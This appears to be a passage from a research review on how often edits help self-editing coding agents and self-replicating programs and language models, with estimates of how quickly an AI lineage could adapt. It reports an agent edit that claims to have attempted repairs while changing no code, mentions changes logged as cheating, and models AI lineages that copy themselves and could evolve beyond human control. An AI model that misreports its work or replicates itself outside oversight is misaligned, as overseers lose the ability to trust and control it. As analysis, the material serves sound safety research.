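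Zhang and colleagues found that new records came mostly in the early generations. The models may have run out of new proposals, or they may have kept proposing new edits while the solutions became harder to improve. Their data do not separate the two explanations. One test would be to apply blind edits to the final solutions and see whether any of them produce improvements that the model does not propose.

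Developers already try to keep their systems from repeating themselves. In several early runs of MadEvolve, all the separate populations converged on nearly identical programs, and the team had to adjust how often the populations exchanged members and how much they explored. ShinkaEvolve filters out near-duplicates before testing them. *LLM-Guided Genetic Improvement* (Even-Mendoza, Brownlee and colleagues, 2025) automatically sorts a model's edits into groups, which makes it possible to recognise many edits that do nothing and potentially skip their tests. Such filters save computing time, but they can't make the model propose anything new. The experiments on repeated rewriting suggest that a different instruction, a model that reasons before it answers, or an occasional blind edit could produce new edits.

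## How often do changes to an agent's own scaffold help?

When a language model edits a coding agent's scaffold, the average edit barely changes the agent's score. By a rough estimate from one experiment, between 30% and 65% of edits helped, mostly by less than three points. More ambitious edits are riskier. In one self-editing system, for example, about half of the new agents could no longer edit code. An agent's score only weakly predicts how well its descendants perform, so an edit that lowers the score can still lead to better agents later.

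### What is different when the agent edits itself

In most of the searches described so far, the editor stayed the same while the program changed. A self-editing agent uses its tools and working loop to rewrite those same tools and loop, so one edit can change both how well it solves tasks and how well it makes the next edit. If an edit breaks the tool that writes files, the agent may be unable to make another edit, which would end its lineage.

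In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a system that several later ones extend. They began with a simple agent that had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and replacing whole files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked a parent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few working offspring. The parent read the logs of its own test runs, proposed a new feature and added it to its own code. The language model's weights never changed. The archive kept every new agent that compiled and could still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

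The best agent solved 50.0% of a set of SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. Successful edits let the agent view a file line by line, replace part of a file instead of the whole file, and make several attempts at a task before choosing the best.

The agent could not change the rules for choosing parents or, as *Hyperagents* (2026) points out, the handcrafted procedure that writes the instructions for each edit. *Hyperagents* describes a version that can also rewrite this procedure.

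### How many edited agents still work?

Only 41 of the 80 new agents in the SWE-bench run (51.3%) could still edit code. The other 39 edits were lethal in the strict sense, because an agent that cannot edit code leaves no offspring. The lethal share is larger than for random mutations in influenza, even though these edits were attempts at improvement.

The edits were also large, since each one added a feature. For comparison, *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later system's best SWE-bench agent took 8 rounds of edits, which added 9,663 lines of code, or about 1,200 per round.

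Zhang and colleagues also tried two restricted versions of their system. In one, the original agent made all the edits. The other had no archive and always edited the latest working agent. In each, only 32.5% of the new agents (26 of 80) could still edit code, compared with 41 of 80 in the full system. If the new agents were independent, chance would produce a gap this large only about 2% of the time. But related agents share flaws, and each percentage seems to come from a single run, so the evidence that self-editing made the agents better editors is suggestive at best.

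The paper does not report how many offspring beat their parent or set a new record. The team promised to release its full logs, which should make it possible to count them.

### How many beat their parent?

Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, provide better data, although they did not set out to measure the fraction of edits that help. Their small scaffold consists of a system prompt and a loop that writes a solution, runs the tests and retries once. A language model proposed edits, and the team scored the edited agents on tasks not used to select them.

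One of their control searches had no basis for ranking its first eight proposals, so it simply took the earliest. Its first edit is therefore an unselected sample of what the model proposes. The team ran this search 12 times in each of four settings, which gives 48 such edits:

| Model and test | Original agent | One unselected edit | Best of 96 edits | After the full search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
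| Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval+ | 82.3% | 81.7% | 85.1% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Polyglot | 57.4% | 57.4% | 60.6% | 65.2% |
| GPT-4o, HumanEval+ | 81.2% | 80.6% | 82.8% | 87.0% |
| GPT-4o, Polyglot | 22.0% | 22.2% | 24.2% | 28.4% |

Unselected edits changed the score by −0.25 points on average, which is indistinguishable from zero, but individual edits had different effects. The edited agents' scores had a standard deviation of 3.4 to 4.0 points across runs, compared with 2.2 to 2.8 for the original agent. The original agent was the same in every run, so its variation must be noise. Subtracting the noise variance leaves a standard deviation of about 2.8 points for the edits' true effects.

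If those effects follow a bell curve, 46% of the edits helped and 12% gained at least 3 points. With only 48 edits, the average effect is uncertain by more than a point in either direction, so the share that helped could be from 30% to 65%. The count also excludes edits that did not apply cleanly, which the system discarded and replaced.

These edits must have been lethal far less often than those in the Darwin Gödel Machine, because the average score did not drop sharply. A short loop has fewer parts that can break, and the test measured only whether the edited agent solved problems, not whether it could still edit itself.

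The "best of 96" column is another case of the winner's curse. Given the estimated spread, the best of 96 edits should beat the original by nearly 7 points. The chosen edits gained only 1.6 to 3.2 points because the team picked them by their scores on just 16 tasks, with four runs each.

Darzi and colleagues screened out some poor edits without running them, using a simple formula that predicts an edit's score from its text. When they used the formula to choose the first edit from eight proposals, the new agent scored an average of 2.1 points higher than the original.

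In each of 30 rounds, Group-Evolving Agents picks two parents, pools their logs and past edits, and produces two offspring, making 60 in total. Weng and colleagues list the edits that raised the score in the ancestry of their three best agents, and 11 remain after removing duplicates. If each was a separate offspring, at least 18% of the 60 beat their parent. The list omits improvements in other branches, but three of the 11 edits gained only one point, which could easily be luck.

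The best agent's listed gains add up to 60 points, but its score rose by only 51, from 20.0% to 71.0%. The list may omit edits that lowered the score, or the team may have scored different stages on different tasks. The team also switched from Claude Haiku 4.5 to the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 after 20 rounds, so part of the rise may be due to the model rather than the scaffold. However, the evolved scaffold did beat the original when both used the same model.

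Other successors also give the editor more information. According to *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026), the Red Queen Gödel Machine adds a reviewer agent that comments on each task before the full test and evolves along with the coding agent. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent compare several of its own failures, or compare its attempt at a task with that of an agent from another lineage. Its search raised an open Qwen model's score on Polyglot from 50.8% to 93.3% by changing only the scaffold.

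Imbue's *LLM-based Evolution as a Universal Optimizer* reports that a growing share of edits fail to help once a search has found the easy gains. Imbue's tool for evolving code and agents therefore first tests each edited version only on the failures the edit was meant to fix, and drops it if none of them improves. The company reports that this often cuts time and cost more than tenfold. If all of that saving came from skipping full tests, at least nine in ten edits failed to fix any of the failures they targeted.

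### An agent's score and the quality of its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine favours high-scoring parents on the assumption that an agent which codes well will also edit itself well. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on finished searches from the Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA, an earlier system that always edits its best agent so far. They compared each agent's score with the best score among its descendants.

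They also tested a different predictor, which pools the results of an agent's whole clade, the biologists' term for an ancestor and all its descendants:

clade score = tasks solved by the agent and its descendants / tasks they attempted

To keep the answer from leaking into the prediction, they left out the agent's own results and the branch that contained its best descendant. These are the correlations with the best descendant's score, first with more weight on agents that had attempted more tasks and then with equal weights:

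| Predictor | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, equal | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own score, SICA | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Own score, Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Clade score, Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

An agent's own score explained only 8–20% of the variation in how good its best descendant was. This share is the square of the correlation between the two.

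The correlation is weak partly because of how it is measured. The first agent in a tree usually has one of the lowest scores, yet the best agent in the tree is by definition its descendant. Other early agents also tend to score low and have many descendants, which lowers the correlation even if good coders are also good editors. Luck in the scores lowers it further. If half of the variation in measured scores were luck, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as about 0.42.

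The clade score's advantage is also less certain than it looks from the largest numbers. With equal weights, it was only slightly better on SWE-bench (0.51 against 0.44), and each row of the table comes from a different search with different agents.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine uses the clade score to choose which agent to edit next. Its budget of 800 task attempts allows about 55 agents under its rules, and its best agent solved 34 of 60 SWE-bench tasks. The best agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine solved 32 and the best from SICA solved 30, so it is hard to tell which method is better. Darzi and colleagues repeated the comparison with 12 runs per setting. Choosing parents by clade score beat choosing them by their own score in all four settings, by 0.9 to 3.6 points. But the clade method tried 144 or 176 edits per run, while the own-score method tried only 24 because it had spent most of its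 budget on preparation.

In a larger search, the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised an agent's score on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks from 53.2% to 61.4%. The same agent improved from 34.8% to 40.1% on tasks from a related benchmark that the search had never used, a gain about two-thirds as large.

### What "beneficial" means for a self-editing agent

Two of the edits that led to the best Darwin Gödel Machine agent, in rounds 4 and 56, lowered the score. A rule that keeps only improvements would have rejected both and lost all the agents descended from them, including the best one. When Zhang and colleagues always edited the highest-scoring agent, the search ended at 39.7% on SWE-bench instead of 50.0%. Some of the apparent setbacks may have been noise, but a search that discards an agent because of an unlucky score still loses its descendants.

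An edit can also matter by changing the share of an agent's offspring that work. Suppose every agent makes four edited copies of itself. If 51.3% of the copies work, each agent leaves 2.05 working offspring on average, and if 32.5% work, it leaves 1.3. The tenth generation would have about 1,300 members in the first lineage and about 14 in the second. An edit that lowered an agent's rate from 51.3% to 32.5% would have s = −0.37, even if it raised the benchmark score.

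An edit to a self-editing agent immediately affects its score and also affects later edits. Counting the offspring that beat their parent measures only the first effect. To measure the second, an experimenter would have to make many further edits to both parent and offspring and compare the results, which would take many times as many evaluations.

How much a scaffold helps also depends on the language model inside it. The scaffold that evolved on SWE-bench raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19.0% to 59.5%. The one that evolved on Polyglot with OpenAI's o3-mini more than doubled o3-mini's score on that benchmark, but raised the scores of two Claude models by only 1.2 and 1.3 points. Zhang and colleagues count these smaller gains as successful transfer, but they are within the noise.

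Some edits survive without doing what they appear to do. Wang and colleagues print part of one that supposedly lets the agent repair errors automatically. The new function identifies errors, writes messages about what it "would attempt" to fix, and reports that it has attempted a repair, but it never changes any code.

### Research loops that keep or discard each change

Automated research loops often have clearer records of successes and failures, but the agent edits another program instead of itself. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, in which a language model edits the code that trains a small language model. According to *Bilevel Autoresearch* (2026), the model proposes a change, the training code runs for 300 seconds, and the loop keeps the change only if the trained model predicts unseen text better than the best version so far.

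Garry's List reproduces a chart from Karpathy's repository with 83 experiments and 15 kept versions, one of which is the unedited baseline. Fortune (2026) reports a longer run that found 20 improvements in 700 experiments over two days. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) count the records in one run of a hybrid method. A conventional optimiser proposed training settings, and a language model could override it on about 30% of turns.

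| Run | Changes tried | Kept, or new record | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy, shorter run | 82 | 14 | 17% |
| Karpathy, two-day run | about 700 | 20 | 3% |
| Hybrid method, all trials | 275 | 24 | 9% |
| Hybrid method, language model's trials | 88 | 6 | 7% |

Karpathy's longer run probably has a lower share of helpful changes because improvements become rarer as the program gets better. The "20 improvements" may also have been counted more strictly than the changes the loop kept.

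Noise alone would produce some of these records. If all versions were equally good, the 1/(n + 1) rule for prompt layouts would give about four records in 82 trials and five in 275. According to @adlrocha's *Auto-research*, some of Karpathy's gains did not reappear in the next session. But the 20 improvements together sped up the training of a larger model by 11%, so at least some were real.

Ferreira and colleagues also let language models edit the training code freely for 24 hours, with about 300 trials per run. They plot the records from these runs but do not state how many there were. Trials ran out of memory 19% of the time with a Qwen model of 0.8 billion weights, 12% with one of 27 billion, and 5% with Claude Opus 4.6. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 87–94% of trials failed, mostly because the edited code crashed.

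The study also includes a random search, which chose values for 14 training settings. Although 56% of its trials ran out of memory, its best result beat that of the 27-billion-weight language model when the model could change only those 14 settings. On the study's measure of prediction error, the starting program scored 0.991, the language model reached 0.9904 and random search reached 0.9873. The language model kept proposing nearly the same settings, much like the models that returned to the same few programs when they repeatedly rewrote code. When the language model could edit the code, it reached 0.9814, better than random search.

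Keeping a change because the score rose is risky when the score can rise for the wrong reason. *Autonomous Optimization of Numerical Algorithms by an AI Agent* (2026) adds further checks that every change must pass, and discards any change marked as cheating in the log. It also keeps failed attempts in the history, which are needed to calculate the fraction of changes that help. *PEAR* (2026) deals with search engines, where user traffic keeps shifting, so a change can score well one week and bring no lasting gain.

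### What about blind edits to a scaffold?

All the self-editing systems above use directed edits. None of their developers deleted or altered parts of a scaffold at random and counted the results. Imbue states that random changes to code would be "extremely inefficient" but gives no data. Any estimate for random scaffold edits must therefore rely on indirect evidence.

A scaffold is ordinary program code with prompts inside it, so random edits to its code should break it about as often as they break other programs. Roughly two-thirds or more of such edits to other programs fail the tests. An agent may be somewhat more tolerant, because the language model can read an error message and try another tool. If the file editor stops working, for example, the agent can still write files from the command line, but it can't work around an error in the main loop.

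Weng and colleagues came closest to testing damaged scaffolds. They put bugs into agents by hand and counted how many rounds of editing the agents needed to repair them. Across five trials, an agent that worked alone needed 5.0 rounds on average, and one that could see the logs and edits of a related agent that still worked needed 1.4. Damage to a scaffold therefore need not be permanent if the agent can still edit, but the experiment doesn't measure how often random edits do damage, because the five bugs were chosen by hand.

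Liu and colleagues' mathematical model helps to explain how far blind edits would fall behind directed ones. An agent has L parts, of which d are faulty, and it solves a task only if all k parts that the task requires are sound:

P(solves a task) = ((L − d) / L)^k

If d of an agent's L parts are faulty, a blind edit hits a faulty part with probability d/L. An editor that has seen the agent fail a task can choose among the k parts involved, at least one of which is faulty. With 100 parts, 20 of them faulty, and 5 parts per task, a blind edit hits a faulty part 20% of the time and an informed one about 30%. When only 2 faulty parts remain, the figures are 2% and 21%. Reading failures therefore helps an editor more as the agent improves. These percentages are upper limits within a simple model, because real parts are not simply sound or faulty, and editing a faulty part does not necessarily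 repair it.

A well-funded team could afford to measure this directly. Weng and colleagues put the cost of running one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks at $120 with Claude Haiku 4.5. At that price, testing 1,000 blind edits would cost $120,000, or less if the team first ran each agent on 10 tasks and dropped the agents that no longer worked. But 60 tasks are too few to detect a gain of 2 or 3 points in a single agent, so the experiment would give a good estimate of how many edits break the agent but a poor estimate of how many improve it.

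## What do mutations do to programs and models that copy themselves?

When a program has to copy itself, a mutation that breaks the copying is lethal. In short self-copying programs that had evolved for a long time, about a third of mutations were lethal and between 0.1% and 3% were beneficial. Self-copying language models seem more fragile. In the simplest such model, every mutation that occurred was lethal. When small models mutated their own weights as they copied them, most populations died out at the highest mutation rate, and some of the others stopped mutating.

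### Why copying makes more mutations lethal

The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors rely on outside software to store and launch each new agent. A self-copying program does this work itself, so part of its code is copying machinery, which mutations can hit. If a share c of mutations lands in the machinery, then

lethal share = c × (lethal share in the machinery) + (1 − c) × (lethal share elsewhere)

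Suppose 80% of mutations in a program's copying machinery are lethal, and 10% of mutations elsewhere in the program are. Then 24% of all mutations are lethal if the machinery makes up a fifth of the program, and 66% are if it makes up four-fifths.

Selecting for task performance can also weaken copying. In *Neural Network Quine*, Chang and Lipson (2018) trained a small network to output its own weights and to recognise handwritten digits. As it improved at one task, it got worse at the other, and training favoured digit recognition.

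### Mutations in digital organisms

The best measurements come from Avida, a simulated world in which short programs compete for memory and processor time. To reproduce, a program must reserve memory, copy itself there and split off the copy (*Does self-replication imply evolvability?*, 2015). Random errors during copying produce mutants, and programs that copy themselves faster leave more offspring.

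LaBar and Adami (2017), in *Evolution of drift robustness in small populations*, let 100 populations of 100 programs and 100 populations of 10,000 evolve for 100,000 generations. They took the most common program from each and tested all 1,250 possible single-instruction changes to it. These are the median shares, which do not add up to exactly 100%:

| Effect of the mutation | Populations of 100 | Populations of 10,000 |
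|---|---|---|
| Lethal | 33% | 37% |
| Cuts fitness by 5% or more | 8.4% | 5.4% |
| Cuts fitness by less than 5% | 11% | 31% |
| Neutral | 40% | 26% |
| Beneficial | 2.6% | 0.08% |

The shares of lethal mutations are close to the 31.6% for influenza, and the shares of neutral mutations are close to the roughly one third in ordinary software. In the large populations, the typical program had one improvement left among its 1,250 possible changes (0.08%), compared with 32 in the small populations.

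Small populations probably have more beneficial mutations available because they keep losing earlier gains. In a population of 100 programs, selection barely acts on mutations that change fitness by less than 1%, so slightly harmful ones sometimes spread by chance, and reversing them is then beneficial. LaBar and Adami argue that small populations can keep their gains only in programs where most harmful mutations do serious damage, because selection reliably removes those mutations. When they moved programs from small and large populations into populations of 50 for 1,000 generations, those from small populations lost 1% of their fitness and those from large populations lost 6%.

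The average mutant was equally fit in both groups, at 61% of its parent's fitness. The mutation rate does change this average. Edlund and Adami found in *Evolution of robustness in digital organisms* that programs under a high mutation rate evolved until, in many cases, up to 30% of mutations were neutral. *The effect of genetic robustness on evolvability in digital organisms* also reports that high mutation rates favoured more robust programs, while population size had no direct effect.

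Mutations can also do less damage to programs that do more than copy themselves. In *Genome complexity, robustness and genetic interactions in digital organisms*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (1999) introduced millions of mutations into two kinds of program. Simple ones had evolved only to copy themselves quickly, and complex ones had also evolved to do calculations that earned them extra processor time. Single mutations did less damage on average to the complex programs. A plausible reason is that more of a complex program lies outside the copying machinery, where a mutation can reduce its processor time without stopping it from copying itself. Mutations also often interacted, and most combinations did less harm than multiplying their separate effects would predict. For example, if two mutations each cut fitness to 90%, multiplying their effects gives 81%.

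### Language models that write out their own genome

In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) ran similar experiments on models with about 10,000 to 1.2 million weights, in a sandbox without network access. In the first design, a model writes out a text, its genome, from which the sandbox produces a new model. Mutations occur because the model samples each character from its own probabilities and occasionally writes a wrong one.

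Hintze followed the simplest version for three generations and took 20 offspring from each. The three generations had 14, 15 and 14 exact copies. The other 17 offspring were all dead, because the genome was almost entirely program code and nearly any mutation broke it. One mutation misspelled a file name, so the sandbox could not find the new model. With only 17 mutants, the true survival rate could be as high as 16%.

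Hintze then added 1,027 bytes of comments (notes the computer ignores) to the original 1,791 bytes. One offspring had a changed word in a comment and worked normally. All 20 of its offspring carried the same change, as did all 20 offspring of one of those, so mutations that do not kill the program are inherited.

If slips fall evenly along the text, about 36% of them now land in the comments, and the lethal share drops from nearly 100% to about 64%. But the lineage is no safer, because the code is as long as before and each copy contains as many lethal slips as before, plus some harmless ones. A low lethal share can simply mean that a genome contains a lot of padding.

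To see whether selection could improve such a model, Hintze built a deliberately poor copier. Only about 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies. Its genome included 48 lines that jointly set properties such as the model's size, and damage to one of these lines could change a property without stopping the program. A hundred of these models competed under a fixed computing budget. In generations 1 to 3, only 7 to 12 of the 100 worked. By generation 16, the share of offspring that were exact copies had risen to 92%. Two mutations caused this increase, each by disabling two of the 48 lines.

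An earlier run shows why fitness has to count working offspring. In that run, Hintze chose parents by how few resources they used to copy themselves. One mutant used very few because it barely trained its offspring, and it took 99 of the 100 parent places in generation 17. None of its offspring could reproduce, so the population was extinct one generation later.

### Why selection lowers the mutation rate

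The 16-generation run improved mainly by making fewer mutations, and experiments in Avida show how strong this tendency can be. In *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008) tested 15 fixed mutation rates. After about 15,000 generations, fitness was highest at roughly 4.6 mutations per program per generation. When they let the rate evolve, it settled more than a hundred times lower, and the populations ended up far less fit. This happened whether the rate started above or below the best value.

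They then made two kinds of program compete directly, identical except that one mutated at the best long-term rate and the other never mutated. The non-mutating kind won all 50 contests in fewer than 40 generations. If a third of mutations are lethal, an average of 4.6 mutations per offspring leaves about 21% of offspring alive (e^(−4.6/3) ≈ 0.21), while every offspring of the non-mutating kind survives. Improvements would eventually have outweighed these deaths, but they came too late.

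How close evolved mutation rates come to the optimum depends on how hard the next improvement is to reach. In simplified worlds where fitness rose step by step, mutation rates evolved to near the optimum. They fell far below it only when a lineage had to pass through several worse versions before reaching a better one.

Mutations do much less harm to bacteria because they are so rare. According to The LTEE, the website of the long-running *E. coli* experiment, even a hundredfold increase in the ancestor's mutation rate would leave most offspring free of mutations. Hintze's simplest model made about 0.33 copying errors per copy, several hundred times the ancestor's rate, and nearly every error was lethal, so copying accurately would have helped it far more than it would help bacteria.

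### When the weights are the genome

In a second design, the offspring inherits the weights directly. The model writes a program that copies its weights and randomly changes a few of them. The text it writes also contains a controller, a table of 64 entries that steers a simple agent in a game of catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones. Among models that wrote a working program, those with better controllers left more offspring, with 20% more for each additional success in 80 trials.

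Hintze evolved 100 populations of 100 models at each of four mutation rates for up to 5,000 generations. Each model had 10,761 weights, so the four rates changed an average of 1.08, 0.32, 0.11 and 0.03 weights per copy.

The controllers started at 50% correct and improved to an average of only 57% to 60%. Meanwhile, the share of working models fell, and higher mutation rates made it fall faster. At the highest rate, most populations died out.

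This is a mutational meltdown, which biologists know from small populations that reproduce without sex:

1. Most mutations with any effect are harmful. Some kill at once and disappear with their carrier. Others do slight damage, for instance by making a model write a faulty copying program a little more often, and offspring inherit that damage.
2. In a small population, only a few members are free of such damage. Sooner or later, by chance, none of them leaves an undamaged copy.
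3. The least damaged version is now worse than before. Without sex, members cannot combine their undamaged parts, so only a rare reverse mutation could restore what was lost. Biologists call this Muller's ratchet, because each loss is hard to undo.
4. As damage accumulates, fewer offspring work. The working population shrinks, chance matters more, and the next loss comes sooner.
5. Eventually no working offspring remain.

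A standard formula shows when the ratchet turns quickly. If each copy receives U harmful mutations on average and each costs a fraction h of fitness, the number of undamaged members in a population of N is about

undamaged members = N × e^(−U/h)

With N = 100, U = 0.5 and h = 0.1, this is 0.7, so the undamaged version disappears almost immediately. Lowering U to 0.05 raises it to about 61, and the undamaged version can last a long time. Keeping U at 0.5 but raising N to 10,000 gives about 67, so large populations are much safer.

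Twelve populations at the highest mutation rate escaped in another way. Their models began to get two characters wrong when writing the line of code that mutates the weights, which turned the rest of the line into a comment. The program still copied the weights but no longer changed them, so every offspring had the same weights as its parent for 20 generations. This change arose independently in all twelve populations.

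The mutation rate helps explain why models benefited when they stopped mutating. At the highest rate, about 66% of offspring have at least one changed weight, so a model that stops mutating can gain a lot. At the lowest rate, only 3% of offspring do, so the model can gain at most 3%. Hintze also tried to forbid exact copying by giving zero fitness to any offspring identical to its parent. All 80 populations in that test died out, either by meltdown or because too few offspring differed from their parents.

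### Keeping the copying machinery apart

In the weights design, the machinery took up 1,430 of the 2,030 bytes that a model wrote, and the same random changes affected both the machinery and the controller. If every change to the machinery were lethal and every change to the controller harmless, 70% of changes would be lethal.

In another experiment, which used a written genome, Hintze directed nearly all variation at the controller. An offspring's controller differed from its parent's in about 4 of 64 letters, and an average of 16 in 20 offspring were identical to the parent everywhere else. At those rates, about 98% of offspring carry a new controller, and at most 20% can die from damage to other parts. In the simplest model, 28% of offspring carried a change, and all of those died.

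The controller's score rose from 47.5% to 100% in 107 steps. An ordinary program that mutated the controller table without a language model improved about as fast, so self-copying hardly slowed adaptation once mutations did not affect the copying machinery. The comparison with the weights design is imperfect because this experiment tracked a single lineage and always continued from one of its best-scoring offspring. The weights design also wrote each controller entry eight times and used the majority value, which can hide small changes.

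The protection was not perfect either. At step 2, a mutation in the training code doubled the computation a copy needed, and it persisted because only the game score counted. At step 97, the part that varies the controller was damaged and could no longer produce three of the twelve possible letters.

*Self-Replicating Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) moves the copying out of the program altogether. Small neural networks occupy the cells of a grid, and the grid's rules copy a network from one cell to another. Only the weights mutate, so mutations can't damage the copying procedure, but they can still kill a cell by lowering its network's output too far. The system also limits each weight change to at most 1, which is meant to exclude catastrophic mutations, although a change of 1 could be large for a weight that is normally close to zero.

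It doesn't help to keep a separate description of the machinery if mutations can change the description. The mathematician John von Neumann proposed a self-reproducing machine with two parts, a passive description and active machinery that both copies the description and builds a new machine from it. Hasegawa (2015), in *On the Evolution of Genotype-Phenotype Mapping*, wrote such a program for Avida and tested all 8,694 single changes to its description. About 90% of the mutants were not viable:

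| What the changed part describes | Instructions | Viable mutants |
|---|---|---|
| Loop that decodes the description | 166 | 5% |
| Preparation for decoding | 28 | 6% |
| Loop that copies the description | 48 | 8% |
| Preparation for copying | 52 | 23% |
| Lookup table used in decoding | 28 | 25% |

The lookup table has one entry for each of the 28 possible instructions. The rest of the program never uses seven of those instructions, so changes to their entries are harmless and account for all of the 25%. Hasegawa designed this program by hand, whereas LaBar and Adami's had evolved for 100,000 generations, which probably explains much of the difference between 90% and about a third.

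Hasegawa calculates that 75 of the mutants (0.9%) would reproduce faster than the original, 60 of them more than twice as fast. At least one of the faster mutants had lost the separation. Hasegawa and McMullin (2013) explain in *Analysing the Mutational Pathways of a von Neumann Self-reproducer* that a single mutation can turn the program into an ordinary self-copier. The self-copier they found needs 22,172 processor steps per copy instead of 52,218, and Hasegawa suspects that other fast mutants work the same way. Selection can therefore remove a separation that a designer built in, if copying without it takes fewer steps.

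### How much carries over to large models

File copies are exact, so a lineage of 10,000 copies of a large language model contains no variation for selection to act on. It therefore doesn't matter whether one mutation in ten or one in a million would help. Large models start in this state, which Hintze's twelve frozen populations reached by evolution.

Variation must then come from somewhere else, such as fine-tuning, a rewritten prompt or a changed scaffold. These edits are probably lethal much less often than those in Hintze's models. A tiny model uses nearly all its weights to reproduce one text exactly, while large models usually still work after small random changes to every weight. The operating system also does most of the work of copying a large model. But an agent that had to arrange its own copying would need to complete several steps correctly, and an edit that made it fail at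 one of them could end its lineage.

Hintze also tested a form of reproduction that cannot be exact, in which a new model learns from text generated by its parent, Qwen3-0.6B (0.6 billion weights). After about two days of training on a data-centre chip, the new model had recovered only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing on seven benchmarks. It kept more of the facts for which the parent's confidence was highest. Most of the variation this copying produces is loss, and Hintze expects each further generation to lose more. Producing a population of 100 better copies would take about four and a half years on one consumer graphics card.

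Hintze concludes that evolution in self-copying lineages may limit itself, because selection favours exact copying. This selection is stronger when edits do more damage. In Hintze's simplest model, 28% of copies died from mutations, so a version that copied exactly would have left 39% more working offspring. If only one copy in ten received an edit and 5% of edits were lethal, exact copying would leave only 0.5% more working offspring per generation. One improvement of 5% every ten generations would offset that advantage.

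## How does the beneficial fraction set the speed at which an AI lineage adapts?

When helpful edits are rare, a lineage adapts at a speed proportional to the beneficial fraction. If a hundred times as many edits help, improvements arrive a hundred times as often. The speed is no longer proportional once many improvements spread at the same time. The size of the improvements matters more than how common they are. What a lineage adapts to depends on who or what selects the copies, and this is the main point of disagreement in a 2026 dispute over whether AI systems could evolve out of human control.

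### Waiting for an improvement

Take a lineage of N copies in which each copy receives U edits per generation on average, and a fraction p of all edits are beneficial. The mutation supply, which is the number of new beneficial edits per generation, is

supply = N × U × p

A lineage of 1,000 copies in which one copy in ten receives an edit (U = 0.1) gets 100 edits per generation. A helpful edit appears about once every 100 generations if the beneficial fraction p is 0.0001, and about once per generation if p is 0.01.

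Most of these improvements disappear while still rare. In a population of constant size, an ordinary copy leaves one new copy on average and an improved one leaves 1 + s, but the actual number varies by chance. If this number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent random events, an improved copy with s = 0.05 has a 35% chance of leaving no copies.

Let x be the chance that an improvement escapes this early loss. It disappears only if the line of every copy it leaves dies out. The number of its copies whose lines survive is also Poisson, with mean (1 + s)x, so

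1 − x = e^(−(1 + s)x)

and for small s the solution is

x ≈ 2s

The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane derived this rule in the 1920s. *Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations* tested it by simulating 200,000 new mutations for each value of s in a population of 250,000. The results were close to 2s when s was small and fell below it as s grew, since a probability cannot exceed 1. At s = 0.05 the equation gives 9.4%, compared with 10% from 2s, and at s = 0.5 it gives 58%, compared with 100%.

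The rule also assumes that the number of copies each individual leaves follows a Poisson distribution. *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* gives a more general version, in which an improvement's chance of survival is 2s/ρ², where ρ² is the variance in that number. For AI agents this variance could be large. Suppose one agent in 50 wins a contract and launches 50 copies, while the others launch none. The average is still one copy each, but the variance is 49, and an improvement with s = 0.05 survives only about 0.2% of the time. But *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context* shows that early loss can become rare if the mutation makes the population much larger. An edit that gives a lineage more computing power might have this effect.

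With the ordinary 2s, the average wait for an improvement that survives is

waiting time = 1 / (2 × N × U × p × s)

For the lineage above, with s = 0.05, this is 1,000 generations if p is 0.0001 and 10 generations if p is 0.01. The calendar time depends on how often agents copy themselves. A thousand generations take six weeks if each lasts an hour, and 19 years if each lasts a week.

### Lineages that test each edit first

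The self-editing agents and prompt searches described earlier do not leave survival to chance. They score each edit before adopting it. If a test costs c and always recognises an improvement, then

cost per improvement = c / p

Weng and colleagues' price of $120 for running an agent on 60 programming tasks gives a sense of scale. The next table compares the lineage above with one that makes the same 100 edits per generation but tests them all:

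| Beneficial fraction, p | Wait without tests | Wait with tests | Cost per improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1,000 generations | 100 generations | $1,200,000 |
| 0.001 | 100 generations | 10 generations | $120,000 |
| 0.01 | 10 generations | 1 generation | $12,000 |

In MadEvolve, 27% of edits beat their parent. At that rate, an improvement would cost about $440. Testing is ten times as fast here because it keeps the nine in ten improvements that would otherwise be lost by chance. It also avoids the wait for an improvement to spread. At s = 0.05, an edit takes about 140 generations to spread from one in 1,000 copies to half the population, whereas a developer can install it in every copy overnight.

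These estimates are too low, though, because 60 tasks are too few to detect a 5% gain. Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many tasks. The amount of testing needed per improvement is therefore roughly proportional to 1/(p × s²), where p is the fraction of edits that help and s is the size of the gain. A lineage whose remaining improvements are small needs a lot of testing to find each one, even if they are common.

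### Why the size of the gains matters

The same square appears without tests. Larger improvements are more likely to survive and also add more when they do, so fitness rises per generation by about

speed = 2 × N × U × p × (average of s²)

Doubling the beneficial fraction p doubles the speed of adaptation, but doubling the size of every gain quadruples it. *Human deleterious mutation rate slows adaptation and implies high fitness variance* likewise found, in simulations of human populations, that the average size of beneficial mutations mattered more than their rate in determining whether fitness rose overall. In one run, 56,255 harmful mutations and 6,387 beneficial ones spread through the whole population. The beneficial ones had much larger effects, so multiplying number by average size gives a total gain about twelve times the total loss from the harmful ones.

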